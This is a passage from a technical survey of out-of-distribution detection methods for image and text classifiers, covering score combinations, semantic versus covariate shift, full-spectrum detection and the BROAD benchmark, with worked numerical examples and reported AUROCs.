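Two Gaussian examples show why they expected the tests to complement each other. The data come from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian above, and the model's only parameter is its mean. For two inputs tested together, the score statistic is $\lVert x_1 + x_2 \rVert^2$. Replacing every coordinate by its absolute value leaves each input's distance from the origin unchanged, so typicality cannot detect the shift. But the two inputs then point in similar directions, which raises the expected score statistic from 6,144 to about 10,055, a change of 25 standard deviations. In the other example, the input is the origin. Its score statistic is 0, so a test that flags only large values misses it, but typicality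 flags it easily.

The first example needs two inputs because, for a single input, the score statistic in this model is $\lVert x \rVert^2$ and typicality is a function of it, so computing both adds no information. Any benefit for single images has to come from the much richer gradients of a real network. The two statistics do seem to differ in real networks, since Bergamin and colleagues found them uncorrelated on ordinary data.

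To combine the tests, they converted each statistic into a p-value, the fraction of held-out training inputs with a larger value, and applied Fisher's method:

$$X^2 = -2\,(\ln p_{\text{typ}} + \ln p_{\text{score}}).$$

If the tests are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for ordinary inputs, which makes it easy to choose a threshold with a given false-alarm rate. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, typicality alone had an AUROC of 0.831, the score test 0.882 and the combination 0.937. The benefit was less consistent for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, where the combination beat both of its parts for three of the five.

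Fisher's method combines the p-values from the typicality test and the score test into one number, $X^2$. Suppose one input has p-values of 0.001 for typicality and 0.5 for the score test, a second has the same values reversed, and a third has 0.022 for both. The product of the p-values is about 0.0005 each time, so all three inputs have an $X^2$ of about 15.2 and a combined p-value of 0.004. The detector flags all three, but its output doesn't show how much each test contributed.

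Dauncey and colleagues computed a separate gradient norm for every layer, 1,353 of them in their Glow model. Norms from distant layers were only weakly correlated. For a model trained on celebrity faces, they plotted the norms of two layers against each other, using batches of five images. At a fixed value of one norm, the other tended to be lowest for faces, higher for CIFAR-10 and highest for a set of small ImageNet pictures. Two norms could therefore help identify the source of a batch as well as detect that it was out of distribution. CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pictures both differ from faces in content and appearance, so the plot does not show whether such norms can separate corruptions from new classes. Even if they can, the method's final step combines them into a single score by fitting a normal distribution to the logarithm of each norm and adding up the deviations.

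### Background and meaning in text

The same questions arise for the likelihoods that language models assign to text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide the features of a text into semantic features, $\phi_s$, which help to predict its label, and background features, $\phi_b$, which do not. In a film review, words such as "beautifully" are semantic and "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, close to what other studies call covariate shift, while a new category of news is a semantic shift.

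If the two sets of features are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum,

$$\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s) + \log p(\phi_b),$$

so an unusual background and an unusual meaning can lower it equally. A classifier's probabilities behave differently. The background has the same distribution for every label, so it cancels, leaving $p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$. In theory, then, a density score should respond to both kinds of shift and a confidence score only to changes of meaning.

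To test this, they further trained GPT-2, a language model, on the ID texts and used it to compute perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4. The confidence score was the maximum softmax probability of RoBERTa, a classifier of similar size. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

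| Training texts | Test texts | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Inference from captions (SNLI) | Inference in other genres (MNLI) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
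| Inference in many genres (MNLI) | Inference in another domain (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Confidence detected both shifts of meaning better than perplexity did, while perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except the last row. Each score responded to both kinds of shift, to different degrees. Confidence was near chance at detecting business reviews, but the classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of them correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews, so its high confidence was reasonable.

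These results suggest that high perplexity with a confident prediction would indicate a change of background, while ordinary perplexity with low confidence would indicate a new meaning. Arora and colleagues recommend choosing a score based on the expected shift, or building hybrid models when both kinds may occur. They did not test whether the two scores together identify the kind of shift in a single text.

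Any such rule would have trouble with repetitive text, which affects a language model's likelihoods roughly as a smooth image affects a flow's. One test set appends "and true is true" five times to sentences from MNLI, which changes the background but not the meaning. The padded sentences tended to have lower perplexity than the originals, giving an AUROC of 0.196. Another set changes the meaning by replacing a word with its antonym, so that the two sentences in each example are nearly identical, and its AUROC was 0.045. A third, built from fixed templates and classed as a background shift, reached 0.983. As with images, whether the score rose or fell depended on how predictable the input was, and both background shifts and changes in meaning could make it more predictable.

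Which score detects which kind of shift may also depend on model size. In these tests, GPT-2 and RoBERTa each had about 110 million parameters. When Arora and colleagues used a RoBERTa three times as large, its confidence score detected the shift from IMDB to Yelp much better and closed the gap with perplexity, but its results on new categories of news hardly changed. They suspect the larger classifier had also learned some background features. If so, low confidence in today's far larger models may be a less specific sign of new meaning than it was in 2021.

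## Scores designed to respond to only one kind of shift

Most scores respond to both new classes and changes in appearance. On ImageNet-OOD, sketches of known classes often scored as more unusual than photographs of new ones. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed full-spectrum detection, a task that penalises detectors for rejecting known classes whose appearance has changed. The detector should reject only new classes, so for the vehicle classifier, it should accept the blurred truck and reject the deer.

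### Subtracting the style of an image

Yang and colleagues built three benchmarks. In the first, a network learns handwritten digits from MNIST and should also accept digits from postal mail and house numbers, but reject letters, clothing, textures and scenes. Earlier experiments used house numbers as examples of new classes, but here they count as known classes. About 78% of the test digits look different from the training digits. The second benchmark starts from CIFAR-10. In the third, a network learns to diagnose COVID-19 using chest X-rays from one source, and should accept X-rays from other hospitals but reject CT scans and X-rays of bones.

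Their score, SEM, splits the features $x$ of an image much as Arora and colleagues split those of a text, into a semantic part $x_s$ and an independent style part $x_n$:

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n).$$

Nobody can measure $x_s$ directly, but dividing by $p(x_n)$ removes the style. This gives

$$o_{\text{SEM}}(x) = -\log p(x_s) = -\log p(x) + \log p(x_n).$$

SEM estimates $p(x)$ from the network's last features. It estimates $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. Both estimates are mixtures of Gaussians.

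Suppose the style of a sharp picture contributes 3 to $-\log p(x)$ and that of a blurred one contributes 10, while a truck's meaning contributes 2 and a deer's contributes 9. The blurred truck and the sharp deer both total 12, so the density alone cannot separate them. Subtracting the style contribution leaves 2 for the truck and 9 for the deer.

The table gives AUROCs for separating new classes from all the known-class images, including those with changed appearance. "Near" classes resemble the training images more than "far" ones do.

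| Training images | New classes | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Near | 0.361 | 0.316 | 0.698 | 0.885 |
| Digits | Far | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.675 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| Chest X-rays | Near | 0.217 | 0.455 | 0.800 | 0.972 |
| Chest X-rays | Far | 0.297 | 0.532 | 0.824 | 0.817 |

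SEM does best in five of the six rows, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is small. MSP and energy fail on digits because of the changed appearance. When Yang and colleagues left out the postal digits and house numbers, the older scores did far better. In that setting, the style term $p(x_n)$ alone had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on every set of new classes, so a detector could pass the usual MNIST benchmark without recognising any digits.

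Subtracting the style accounts for only part of SEM's advantage. On the digit benchmark, the density of the last features alone reached 0.873 for near classes (letters and clothing) and 0.608 for far ones (textures and scenes). Subtracting the style raised these figures to 0.885 and 0.697, so it helped considerably with the far classes but hardly at all with the near ones.

### When the style does not cancel

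If style and meaning are not independent, the subtraction gives something else:

$$-\log p(x_s, x_n) + \log p(x_n) = -\log p(x_s \mid x_n).$$

This measures how unusual the meaning is for that style. Suppose 49% of training pictures show ships on blue backgrounds, 49% show trucks on grey ones, and 1% show each of the opposite combinations. Half of all the pictures show trucks, so a purely semantic score for a truck would be $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. But only 2% of the blue pictures show trucks, so a truck on a blue background scores $-\log 0.02 = 3.91$. An ideal version of SEM with perfect density estimates would still tend to flag it, although both the class and the background are familiar.

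SEM also takes its two densities from different layers. A good classifier discards some of an image's style before the last layer, so subtracting all the style measured in the first layer can remove too much. In the example above, suppose only half the style contribution reaches the last layer. A sharp truck then scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. A deer in an extremely odd style, with a style contribution of 30, scores 9 + 15 − 30 = −6, which makes it appear more familiar than the truck.

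This may explain some of SEM's failures. In the test without altered digits, its AUROC for textures was only 0.773, while the four older scores all exceeded 0.99. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 pictures from chest X-rays was 0.525, although people can easily tell them apart.

### One score for appearance and one for class

SEM computes a style term and then subtracts it, so its output doesn't show that a camera has come loose. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) derived two scores, both of which an operator could keep. They call semantic shift "concept shift".

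Their derivation starts from a classifier's confidence, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its probabilities $p$ to the uniform distribution $u$ over $M$ classes. The divergence is zero when all classes are equally likely. Writing $f_i$ for the logits,

$$\text{KL}(u \,\|\, p) = \log \sum_{j} e^{f_j} - \frac1M \sum_i f_i - \log M.$$

The first term lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\log M$. The divergence therefore lies between $U - \log M$ and $U$, where $U$ is the largest logit minus the average logit. Each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector $w_i$, and the cosine of the angle $\phi_i$ between them. The feature length is common to all the logits, so

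$$U = \underbrace{\lVert z \rVert}_{g} \; \underbrace{\Big( \max_j \lVert w_j \rVert \cos\phi_j - \frac1M \sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert \cos\phi_i \Big)}_{h}.$$

Tian and colleagues use the norm $g$ to score covariate shift because they expect a degraded image to activate the network more weakly. They use the angle term $h$ to score new classes, whose features should point less clearly toward any one known class. Both terms are lower for unusual inputs, so the OOD scores are $-g$ and $-h$.

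In a simple example, three known classes have weight vectors of length one that point 120 degrees apart. The cosines of the angles between a feature vector and these weight vectors always sum to zero, so $h$ is the cosine of the angle to the nearest one. In this example, blur halves the feature norm without changing the direction, and a deer's features point halfway between two weight vectors, at 60 degrees to each. The table gives the values, along with SEM's scores from the earlier example when the style cancels exactly.

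| | Known class | New class |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar appearance** | Sharp truck: $g = 10$, $h = 1$; SEM 2 | Sharp deer: $g = 10$, $h = 0.5$; SEM 9 |
| **Changed appearance** | Blurred truck: $g = 5$, $h = 1$; SEM 2 | Blurred deer: $g = 5$, $h = 0.5$; SEM 9 |

SEM separates the columns, which is all that full-spectrum detection requires. The pair $(g, h)$ also separates the rows, so the operator would know to fix the camera for both blurred pictures and to add a class for both deer. Multiplying $g$ and $h$ back into $U$ loses this information, because the product is 5 for both the blurred truck and the sharp deer.

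### What the two scores measure in practice

Tian and colleagues tested the scores on datasets that correspond to the table's four cells. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as new classes of similar appearance, corrupted CIFAR-10 as changed appearance, and house numbers as both. These are the AUROCs against ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Shifted images | Norm | Angle term | Product |
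|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.923 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.780 |
| House numbers | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

Each score responds more to its intended shift, but only by two or three points. If each responded to only one kind of shift, the norm would be at 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and the angle term would be at 0.5 for the corrupted pictures.

Even this partial separation required a modified network. Training pushes the logits to be large on every training image, which leaves the norm and the angle less free to vary with the input. Tian and colleagues added two small layers that separately supply some of the logits' size. In an ordinary network, the angle term, which was meant to detect new classes, was more sensitive to blur than the norm was. For the strongest motion blur, the angle term had an AUROC of 0.814 and the norm 0.727. In the modified network, the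 angle term had an AUROC of 0.822 and the norm 0.913.

The two scores differed more in AUROC when CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 supplied the new classes, with 0.797 for the angle term and 0.607 for the norm. Their product reached 0.714, so merging the scores also made detection worse here than using the angle term alone.

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* acknowledges on its project page that the separation is mainly conceptual. Noise also makes an image's class more ambiguous, so both scores can rise and fall together. The severity of the shift also matters. Both scores detected stronger blur more easily, and classes far from CIFAR-10, such as lamps and sunflowers, more easily than near ones, such as buses and pickup trucks. None of these tests directly compared corrupted images with new classes.

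If the norm mostly reflected appearance, removing it should make a detector more tolerant of changed appearance. The method in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) provides a rough test of this. It ranks an input's last-layer activations by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in the training data. If the averages are 1, 4 and 9, for example, the activations (2, 10, 3) and (20, 100, 30) both become (1, 9, 4). After this replacement, all inputs have the same norm and differ only in which activations are large.

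The rank-based method computes the energy of the altered activations. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.840 for ordinary energy. On the full-spectrum version, which adds altered images of known classes, both scores dropped about 17 points, to 0.703 and 0.667. On a 200-class subset, the same change lowered the method's AUROC from 0.895 to 0.636 and energy's from 0.875 to 0.590. Fixing the norm therefore improved detection somewhat but removed little of the sensitivity to appearance. ASH, which removes the weaker activations and enlarges the rest, did better than either in the full-spectrum tests, with 0.763 on the full benchmark and 0.672 on the subset. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes close to the known ones, the rank-based method was near chance in both tests, at 0.515 and 0.474.

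### What training labels leave out

A score that ignores appearance still has to recognise a new class, and the training labels limit which new classes a classifier can recognise. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, proved a version of this limit for a simple model. Each class $i$ is a Gaussian cloud with centre $\mu_i$ and variance 1 in every direction, and the classifier is linear. They define the semantic space as all directions built from differences between the known centres,

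$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \mu_2 - \mu_3,\; \dots,\; \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\},$$

and the covariate space as the directions that remain. The theorem states that if two clouds have centres with the same component in $S$, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both. No score computed from those outputs can then separate them, and neither can several such scores read together.

The proof uses the fact that all known classes have the same average outside $S$, so an input's position there doesn't help predict its label. Training normally includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the weights in those directions to zero. The proof also assumes that the classifier predicts all classes equally often on average, and that each weight has the same sign as the covariance between its input and the class probability.

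Suppose cars are centred at (−2, 1) and trucks at (2, 1). Their difference is (4, 0), so $S$ is the horizontal direction, and the classifier learns to use only the first coordinate. Now place the deer at (2, 6), five units above the trucks. The first coordinate has the same distribution for deer as for trucks, so MSP and energy each have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for distinguishing deer from trucks. The second coordinate, which the classifier does not use, would by itself separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9998.

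If the deer lie at (0, 1) instead, midway between cars and trucks, the classifier is unsure about them, and MSP separates them from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.855. But if blur weakens the evidence for a truck and moves the trucks to (0, 1) as well, their scores have the same distribution as the deer's. The name "semantic space" is therefore slightly misleading, because the space contains whatever affects the choice between known labels, and a corruption can affect that choice too.

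Long and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of dogs, using deep networks that do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. By their count, ImageNet-1K contains 126 dog breeds. They trained one ResNet-18 with 100 of the breeds as separate classes, and another with the same 100 breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 other classes. They then measured how well ten detectors separated the 26 remaining breeds from the 100 familiar ones. The AUROCs ranged from 0.610 to 0.754 with separate classes and from 0.484 to 0.523 with merged classes. The second network could still detect new kinds of object, with AUROCs of 0.667 to 0.824.

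The ten detectors included nearest neighbours and a variant of the Mahalanobis score, which the theorem does not cover because they use features. They failed too, presumably because training did little to make the network learn features that distinguish breeds. As with the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, whether this is a fault depends on what the classes are for. A user who cares about breeds needs either different labels or features learned in another way.

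### Altered known classes against ordinary new ones

Models trained on captioned images learn from more than a fixed list of labels, so one might expect them to do better. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 existing detectors and their own method, CoOD, with a CLIP model. The known classes were 314 ImageNet classes, shown in sketches, renditions, difficult photographs and a newer set of photographs. The new classes were the other 686, shown in the original ImageNet photographs.

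CoOD uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket. One of its scores measures how well the parts match, and the other measures whether their arrangement resembles that in training images. CoOD adds the two with a fixed weight, so its final output is a single number. It reached an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.498 to 0.690 for the existing detectors. A version that also uses the names of likely new classes reached 0.801.

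This setup covers only two cells of the two-by-two table, known classes with a changed appearance and new classes with a familiar appearance. In principle, a score could do well by flagging ordinary photographs, without recognising any objects. That is unlikely to explain CoOD's result, because CoOD also reached 0.962 when both the known classes and the new material appeared in ordinary photographs.

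The other detectors' low scores also have two possible causes. The known images look unusual, and many of the 686 new classes resemble known ones. In another test, the known classes were household objects photographed from odd angles, the new images showed scenes, plants and textures, and the same 14 detectors reached AUROCs of 0.842 to 0.990 with the same CLIP model. Changed appearance alone therefore does not produce AUROCs near 0.5. Measuring how much it contributes would require repeating the first test with ordinary photographs of the 314 known classes.

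CoOD is still far from reliable. A threshold that passes 95% of the altered known-class images also passes 58.1% of the new-class images. Given 900 altered known-class images and 100 new-class images, CoOD would flag about 45 altered images and 42 new-class images, so about half of the flagged images would be from new classes. The best of the 14 older detectors on this measure would flag 21 of the 100 new-class images.

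Liu and colleagues choose the weight between CoOD's two scores using either a validation set or artificial OOD images made by rotating and blurring pictures. Using the artificial images favors weights that make the detector more sensitive to blur, but full-spectrum detection requires it to be insensitive to blur.

### Using the corruption that a stream of inputs shares

A stream of images from a deployed camera contains information that a single image lacks. For example, fog affects images of familiar vehicles and unknown obstacles together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a method that uses this information by processing inputs in batches and keeping two running averages of their features, one for known classes and one for new ones.

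DART has no labels, so it splits the first batch with MSP, placing a threshold where it best divides the scores into two groups. The average features of the groups become the first two prototypes, $m_{\text{ID}}$ and $m_{\text{OOD}}$. It then scores each later input by its relative distance to them:

$$o_{\text{DART}}(x) = \frac{\lVert z(x) - m_{\text{ID}} \rVert}{\lVert z(x) - m_{\text{ID}} \rVert + \lVert z(x) - m_{\text{OOD}} \rVert}.$$

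After each batch, DART splits the inputs again using this score, discards outliers, and moves each prototype part of the way toward its group's new average. It does this at several layers and averages the scores, because noise and blur disrupt different layers. It regularly checks whether the prototypes have swapped places.

Suppose known classes lie at (0, 0), new ones lie at (0, 4), and fog adds (6, 0) to both. A detector that measures distance from the original centre gives known inputs a score of 6 in fog, higher than the 4 that new classes had in clear weather, so its old threshold flags everything. Once DART's prototypes have moved to (6, 0) and (6, 4), the known inputs score 0 and the new ones score 1, as they did before the fog. The fog shifts the input and both prototypes by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the prototypes are subtracted from the input. SEM, by contrast,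 has to estimate the density of a style to remove it.

Lee and colleagues applied 15 severe corruptions to ImageNet images and to five datasets of new content. DART averaged an AUROC of 0.891, and the next best method averaged 0.800. Nearest neighbours and a single-layer Mahalanobis score, which compare inputs with clean training data, fell to 0.378 and 0.263. On corrupted CIFAR-100, DART's AUROC was 0.777, lower than the 0.836 of a competing method that also updates itself during use.

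These results depend on the stream. In the main tests, new classes made up half of every batch and all came from one dataset. When all five datasets were mixed, DART's AUROC on clean images fell to 0.681, because one average described such varied inputs poorly. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1% of inputs are new, provided the prototypes start in good positions. But it divides every batch into two groups, so on a stream of only sharp and blurred trucks, it could track blur as if it were a new class.

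DART's score is designed to ignore the shared corruption, but if the mix of classes stays steady, the prototype for known classes moves when the appearance of the whole stream changes. An operator who saved the prototype's starting position could use that movement to measure covariate shift separately from the score for new classes. DART outputs only the relative distance, so a camera that gradually works loose would produce no alert as long as the prototypes kept up with the change in the images.

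## BROAD: existing detectors tested on five kinds of shift

Most of the experiments above compared new classes with changes in appearance. A deployed classifier may also receive images altered to fool it, images generated by a program, and photographs that show two known objects at once. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023; presented at NeurIPS in 2024) introduced BROAD, a benchmark that tests detectors on all five kinds of shift. Its known classes are those of ImageNet-1K, and twelve datasets represent the shifts.

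### The five kinds of shift

BROAD uses the existing datasets iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O for new classes. For corruptions, it uses blur, noise, snow and increased brightness from ImageNet-C, each at the highest of five strengths.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. The correct label stays the same, so by the earlier definitions this is a covariate shift, but an operator who finds one should look for an attacker rather than a loose camera. Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran two standard attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, against a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tested each network on the images altered to fool it and on those altered to fool the other, because an attack on one network often fools another. The ViT correctly classified 85.3% of the original images,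 77.1% after the PGD attack on the ResNet-50, and 0.4% after the PGD attack on the ViT itself.

The synthetic images show known classes but differ from the training photographs in their source. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team generated 25 images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet-1K, and 25 with Stable Diffusion 2, prompted with the class name. The ResNet-50 correctly labelled 88.6% of the BigGAN images, compared with 74.2% of real photographs and 47.4% of the Stable Diffusion images. A newspaper might want to reject both synthetic sets, while a shop sorting product pictures might accept the BigGAN images.

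In an image with several labels, every object belongs to a known class but no single label is right, so the image fits neither of the earlier definitions. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting dangerous objects that labels a photograph of a knife and a hat as "hat". Cropping the picture or allowing two answers might help, but sharpening it or adding a class would not.

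To build the set of images with several labels, the team found 17 classes that ImageNet shares with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They took the COCO images that showed at least two of these classes and chose the 2,000 in which the second-largest class covered the largest share of the picture. COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet ones in other ways, so the team made a control set of 2,000 COCO images that each showed only one of the classes. Most detectors were near chance on the control set. With the ViT, MSP had an AUROC of 0.532 there, compared with 0.719 on the images with several labels.

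### Results for the vision transformer

The table gives AUROCs against ordinary ImageNet images, averaged over the datasets for each kind of shift. One Mahalanobis score uses only the last layer, and the other averages the distances from all layers. DICE computes the energy after removing the classifier's less important weights.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several labels | Average |
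|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Energy | 0.955 | 0.597 | 0.659 | 0.838 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| DICE | 0.557 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |

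Every detector does poorly on at least one kind of shift. Of the 17 existing scores tested, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance is the best at detecting adversarial images and corruptions, but the worst at detecting images with several labels.

The distance's AUROC of 0.261 means that an image with several labels scored as more unusual than an ordinary image in only 26% of pairs, so the distance did respond to these images, but in the wrong direction. A detector that flags only high scores will therefore flag them even less often than ordinary photographs. Flagging low scores instead would raise the AUROC to 0.739, higher than any of the 17 scores achieves in the normal direction. But that would ruin the detection of corruptions, and an operator would not know to reverse the rule without having seen images with several labels.

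The distance could probably tell these two kinds of shift apart if its direction were kept. Of the four corruptions, it detects brightness least well (AUROC 0.863). Even so, if the scores in each group were bell-shaped with the same spread, a brightened image would score higher than an image with several labels in about 96% of pairs. This is an exception to the weak claim, and like the signed score in the Gaussian example, it depends on the two shifts moving the score in opposite directions.

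Guille-Escuret and colleagues do not explain why images with several labels look so typical, but averaging might be the reason. Suppose an ordinary image deviates from the centre of its class by about 1 in each of 100 directions, so its squared distance from the centre is 100. If the features of a picture with two objects are the average of two such vectors, the independent deviations partly cancel and contribute only 50. The picture also lies halfway between the two class centres, which adds a quarter of the squared distance between them. If that squared distance is 100, the total is 75, and the picture looks more typical than an ordinary one. The distance between centres should add more in the last layer, where training has pushed the classes further apart, which is consistent with the AUROC above 0.5 in that layer.

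The averages for each kind of shift also combine opposite results. MSP's average AUROC on adversarial images is 0.585, but it scores 0.616 to 0.736 on three of the four sets and 0.266 on the fourth, which uses the PGD attack on the ViT itself. A successful attack can make a network very confident in a wrong answer, and MSP then ranks the image as ordinary.

### The pattern changes with the network

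The last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the highest average of the existing scores on the ViT but the third-lowest on the ResNet-50, at 0.622. Its AUROC for images with several labels was 0.634 on the ViT and 0.389 on the ResNet-50, so these images fell on opposite sides of the ordinary ones in the two networks. The length of the logit vector reversed in the same way for corruptions, with an AUROC of 0.400 on the ViT and 0.828 on the ResNet-50. An operator who had learned which shifts raise a score and which lower it would have to learn this again after replacing the network.

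*One Model, Many Behaviors* measured how much the network affects detection by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. It used four groups of OOD images, ranging from new classes close to the known ones to artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. The image group explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of detector and network explained another 21%, far more than either the detector or the network did alone.

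### Broader tests in 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks show the same inconsistency. *TASTE* compares detectors for a ResNet-50 on adversarial images and on five datasets of house numbers, scenes and textures. MSP had an AUROC of 0.254 on the adversarial images and 0.866 on the five datasets, and ViM had 0.376 and 0.943. SCOPED, a score computed from a diffusion model, did better on the adversarial images, with 0.787 and 0.479. A version of the paper's new method had the highest overall AUROC, with 0.774 and 0.849, although it was not the best on either group.

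Models trained on captioned images have not removed the problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP-based detectors on difficult new classes, known classes whose appearance had changed, and data from real applications, and found that no detector was consistently the best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the preferred detector can change when only the underlying model is replaced, or when the known classes come from a different domain.

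A detector can be inconsistent even within one narrow kind of shift. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. With a skin-lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink marks, which are similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ones. They traced such differences to directions in which the training features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions, so it can underestimate how unusual a mark is when its colour differs strongly from the lesion's.

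Synthetic images pose another difficulty because generators keep changing. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tests five detectors trained to recognise AI-generated art. They missed about 4,300 to 5,800 of 10,000 images from a newer version of Stable Diffusion than those used in training. BROAD's results for BigGAN and Stable Diffusion 2 may therefore have little bearing on images from current generators.

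### A Gaussian mixture fitted to several scores

Since different detectors fail on different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. They treated the scores of an image as a vector $s(x)$ and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the vectors of ordinary images. The new OOD score is the negative log-density of the vector:

$$o_{\text{mix}}(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \, \mathcal N\big(s(x);\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i\big).$$

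Here cloud $i$ has weight $\pi_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$. Estimating a density is much easier for a few scores than for hundreds of features or thousands of pixels.

They chose the scores without OOD examples. They measured the correlations between scores on held-out ImageNet images and avoided keeping several that were highly correlated, preferring the one that better detected the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. They also dropped two scores that were close to chance at detecting those mistakes. But they kept the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of only 0.549 on this task with the ViT, so the selection involved some judgement. ODIN, which they also chose, used default settings that earlier researchers had tuned for detecting new classes.

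The ViT's mixture used eight scores. The team fitted it to correctly classified images from a held-out set of 45,000, because misclassified images can have unusual scores without being OOD. They again chose $n$ based on how well the mixture detected the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. They set it to 10, but the choice made little difference. For the ViT, the average AUROC over the five kinds of shift was 0.837 with ten clouds and 0.829 with one.

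In the main results, the mixture had an average AUROC of 0.844 on the ViT, against 0.776 for the best single detector. It scored 0.950 on new classes, 0.827 on adversarial images, 0.785 on synthetic images, 0.928 on corruptions and 0.733 on images with several labels. On three of the five kinds, at least one single detector did better, but none did as well across all five. The mixture can also use low values of the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, because they are rare too.

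On the ResNet-50, the mixture from Guille-Escuret and colleagues beat the best single detector by about two points, less than the 4.04 points they report. Their figure is the difference between the mixture (0.739) and ReAct (0.698). But their table also includes SHE, a detector that compares features with stored class patterns, and SHE averages 0.719.

Computing the eight scores and the mixture takes 11.5 times as long as classifying an image with the ViT alone. One of the eight, CADet, takes five times as long by itself, because it compares several altered copies of the image. A mixture of five fast scores adds 25% to the classifier's running time and still averages 0.827. It seems the better choice for most uses, since it keeps about three quarters of the improvement.

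### Ordinary scores in a rare combination

The mixture can flag an image even if none of the image's scores is unusual by itself. Suppose two scores each have mean 0 and variance 1 on ordinary images, with a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. An image scores −1.5 on the first and 1.5 on the second. Neither value is unusual by itself, since about 13% of ordinary images lie at least that far from the mean on either score.

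For two such scores with correlation $\rho$, the squared Mahalanobis distances of two points are

$$d^2(-a, a) = \frac{2a^2}{1 - \rho}, \qquad d^2(a, a) = \frac{2a^2}{1 + \rho}.$$

With $a = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the squared distances are 22.5 for the image with opposite scores and 2.5 for the image that scores 1.5 on both. The fraction of ordinary images that lie farther out is $e^{-d^2/2}$, which is about one in 77,000 for the first image and 29% for the second. Separate thresholds on the two scores would pass both images, but a threshold on the joint density would flag the one with opposite scores.

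The effect depends on the correlation. If the two scores were independent, both squared distances would be 4.5, and 11% of ordinary images would lie farther out than either point. Leaving out highly correlated scores avoids redundancy but may remove some of the pairs whose unexpected disagreement would be most informative.

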